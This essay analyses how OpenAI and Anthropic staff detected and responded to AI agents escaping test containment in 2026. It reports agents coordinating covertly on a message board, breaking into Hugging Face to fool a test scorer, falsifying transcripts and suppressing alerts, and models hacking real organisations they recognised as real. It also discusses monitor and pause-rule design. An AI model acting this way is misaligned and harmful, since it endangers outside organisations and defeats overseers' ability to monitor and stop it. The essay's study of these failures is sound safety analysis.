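At NEADS, Powell asked whether the hijacking was real or part of the exercise, and only one could be true. The activity on 27 June was part of a test but also real, because the agents had taken control of a service that OpenAI used for other work.

Tracing an alert to a test is reassuring only if harmless activity is more likely than dangerous activity to come from a test. On a network that exists for training and testing models, nearly all activity comes from training or tests, whether or not an agent has got out. Learning that the alert came from a test should therefore have barely changed the odds of danger.

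Responders can learn more by asking whether the agents have done anything the test did not require. ExploitGym required each agent to attack the software it had been given, but not to exchange messages with other agents, and OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another. Their messages therefore already gave the responders good grounds for stopping the run.

### Four chances to stop

OpenAI's staff noticed trouble on four occasions, and comparing them gives some idea of how much the test setting mattered.

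A team saw agents using the internet without permission, yet the activity continued into June. An attack test is unlikely to explain this, because in May the agents were in training and the tasks OpenAI describes were unrelated to hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet, and another needed a file about proteins.

On 5 July the responders treated what they found as a security hole rather than as something normal. They cancelled the agents' login details, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The cyber tests then resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the message board and its significance were "not apparent" to the leaders handling the incident. But the team in May and the responders on 27 June had both seen agents exchanging messages. Turner likewise found that different people held different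 parts of the information in the disasters he studied.

On 19 July an alert again led back to ExploitGym. This time staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. They had stronger evidence than in June and had already dealt with one intrusion, so the two decisions are not strictly comparable. Still, they stopped the runs even though they knew the activity came from an attack test.

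Four occasions at one company can't settle the question, but missing procedures fit them better as an explanation than a blind spot created by the test. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. It had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it started only afterwards to add rules on when staff must escalate this kind of behaviour and who may decide to stop a run. The test setting may well have contributed on 27 June, the only occasion that closely fits the blind-spot explanation.

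### Seventy thousand messages

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task.

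Wohlstetter's analysts had to pick out faint signals from a great deal of noise, whereas the signals here were so explicit that anyone who had read a page of the messages would have known something was wrong. But OpenAI had mostly monitored models' reasoning during internal coding work. Its monitors for misbehaving models were not running in the tests where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report on a post the company published on 29 October.

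OpenAI also had a clue about which agents to watch. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A developer that can watch only some of its agents could start with those stuck on tasks that no model has solved.

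The review cannot explain why staff let the tests continue. It focused on 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI had defined as in scope, according to Greenblatt (2026). It excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. Almost everything the public knows about the staff's decisions therefore comes from OpenAI.

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. Those are different failures, and staff did see one sign, on 27 June. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, escapes were not freak events, though the figure means little without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and when it discovered the escapes.

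An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### Models that thought it was a drill

After OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

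The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told each model it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

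| Model | Runs | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It got into one organisation's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of real data | It recognised in every run that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Its code ran on 15 outside systems, and it got into a security company | It considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
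| An internal research model | 1 | It scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one organisation's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Here the models mistook the real world for an exercise. Their instructions had in effect presented everything they might meet as part of an exercise, and they did not always drop that assumption when they met contrary evidence. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. In two of the four Opus runs, the model decided that a company it knew to be real must be part of the challenge.

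Anthropic notes that the model that stopped was also the newest of the three, but rightly warns against concluding much from three incidents in three different tests. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the models. The strongest evidence against that conclusion is the four runs that continued against a system the model had identified as real.

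No warning reached Anthropic's staff for them to dismiss as part of the test, because nobody was monitoring the test logs in real time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. Some of the evidence had been in the records for about three months, and it took two days to find once people looked for it.

The test setting may still have mattered at an earlier stage. Anthropic observes that a test environment containing only fictional scenarios can seem low-risk, but does not say that this is why nobody was watching. A manager who assumes the risk is low has little reason to pay for monitoring, and without monitoring will receive no evidence that the assumption is wrong. This false reassurance would take effect months before anybody had an alert to misread.

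Anthropic says it will expand its continuous monitoring of test records and check its outside partners more rigorously. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet.

### When in doubt, pause

OpenAI has changed how its staff should handle alerts like the one on 27 June. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams cannot prove within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

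The last rule reverses the burden of proof, so staff must pause unless they can show that an alert is false. Suppose (the figures are invented) that OpenAI gets 100 serious alerts, two of them real escapes, and that staff can clear 80 of the 98 false ones in half an hour. They would pause 20 times, 18 of them unnecessarily, and catch both escapes. If they paused only when they could prove an escape, and could prove only one of the two, they would pause once and let the other escape continue.

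In signal detection terms, the rule lowers the criterion for responding but does not make staff better at telling an escape from a harmless oddity. After 18 pointless pauses, they may start declaring alerts false too quickly. They could also count an alert as false just because it came from a test. OpenAI's planned list of escalation triggers should help prevent this, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get round boundaries, whatever the setting.

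OpenAI is also building tools to shut down a category of tests at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

### Testing the new alarms

OpenAI checked its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI seems to have counted from a later escape than the first, because in its own timeline agents reached an outside website more than three days before the break-in.

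Diario TI reports that no independent check of this result has appeared. OpenAI also expanded the system after studying this incident, so the replay is rather like testing airport screeners on images they have already practised with. The replay also measures only when the alert would have come, not whether anyone would have acted on it, and the test continued after an alert on 27 June.

A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. Staff had evidently become much more ready to stop. But the incident happened during training, so it does not show whether they would react as quickly to the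 same alert during an attack test.

Monitoring built around one past incident can also miss a different kind of incident. OpenAI's first detectors look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. The company is still finding out whether they catch unfamiliar misbehaviour, so it sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to a more careful reviewer. If the detectors miss a new behaviour entirely, the formula used for phishing reports gives about a 51% chance that the reviewer receives at least one of 14 separate instances. With 60 instances, the chance is about 95%.

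Random checks will probably miss an agent that misbehaves once, but if hundreds of agents misbehave in the same way, the checks will almost certainly reveal the problem, provided the reviewer recognises it. These checks are a modest version of the monitoring that scenario planners need for events outside their scenarios.

The monitors themselves may be vulnerable. According to the Associated Press' account of Bonta's lawsuit, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Accounts of July also differ. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both can be right if the monitors read a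 record other than those transcripts.

For its more sensitive work, OpenAI now uses a system that compares an agent's transcript with network records to determine whether to alert a person. The network records serve as independent evidence, which NORAD's officers also looked for in 1979.

By November OpenAI had gone further, announcing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it will train its most advanced models without live internet access and that it monitors every internal use of such models with tools. It also holds continuous attack exercises in which teams of its strongest models try to escape. These will set off many of the same alerts as a real escape, so responders will need to know which drills are under way. A schedule would help, but an agent can really escape during a drill, so somebody still has to check how far it has gone.
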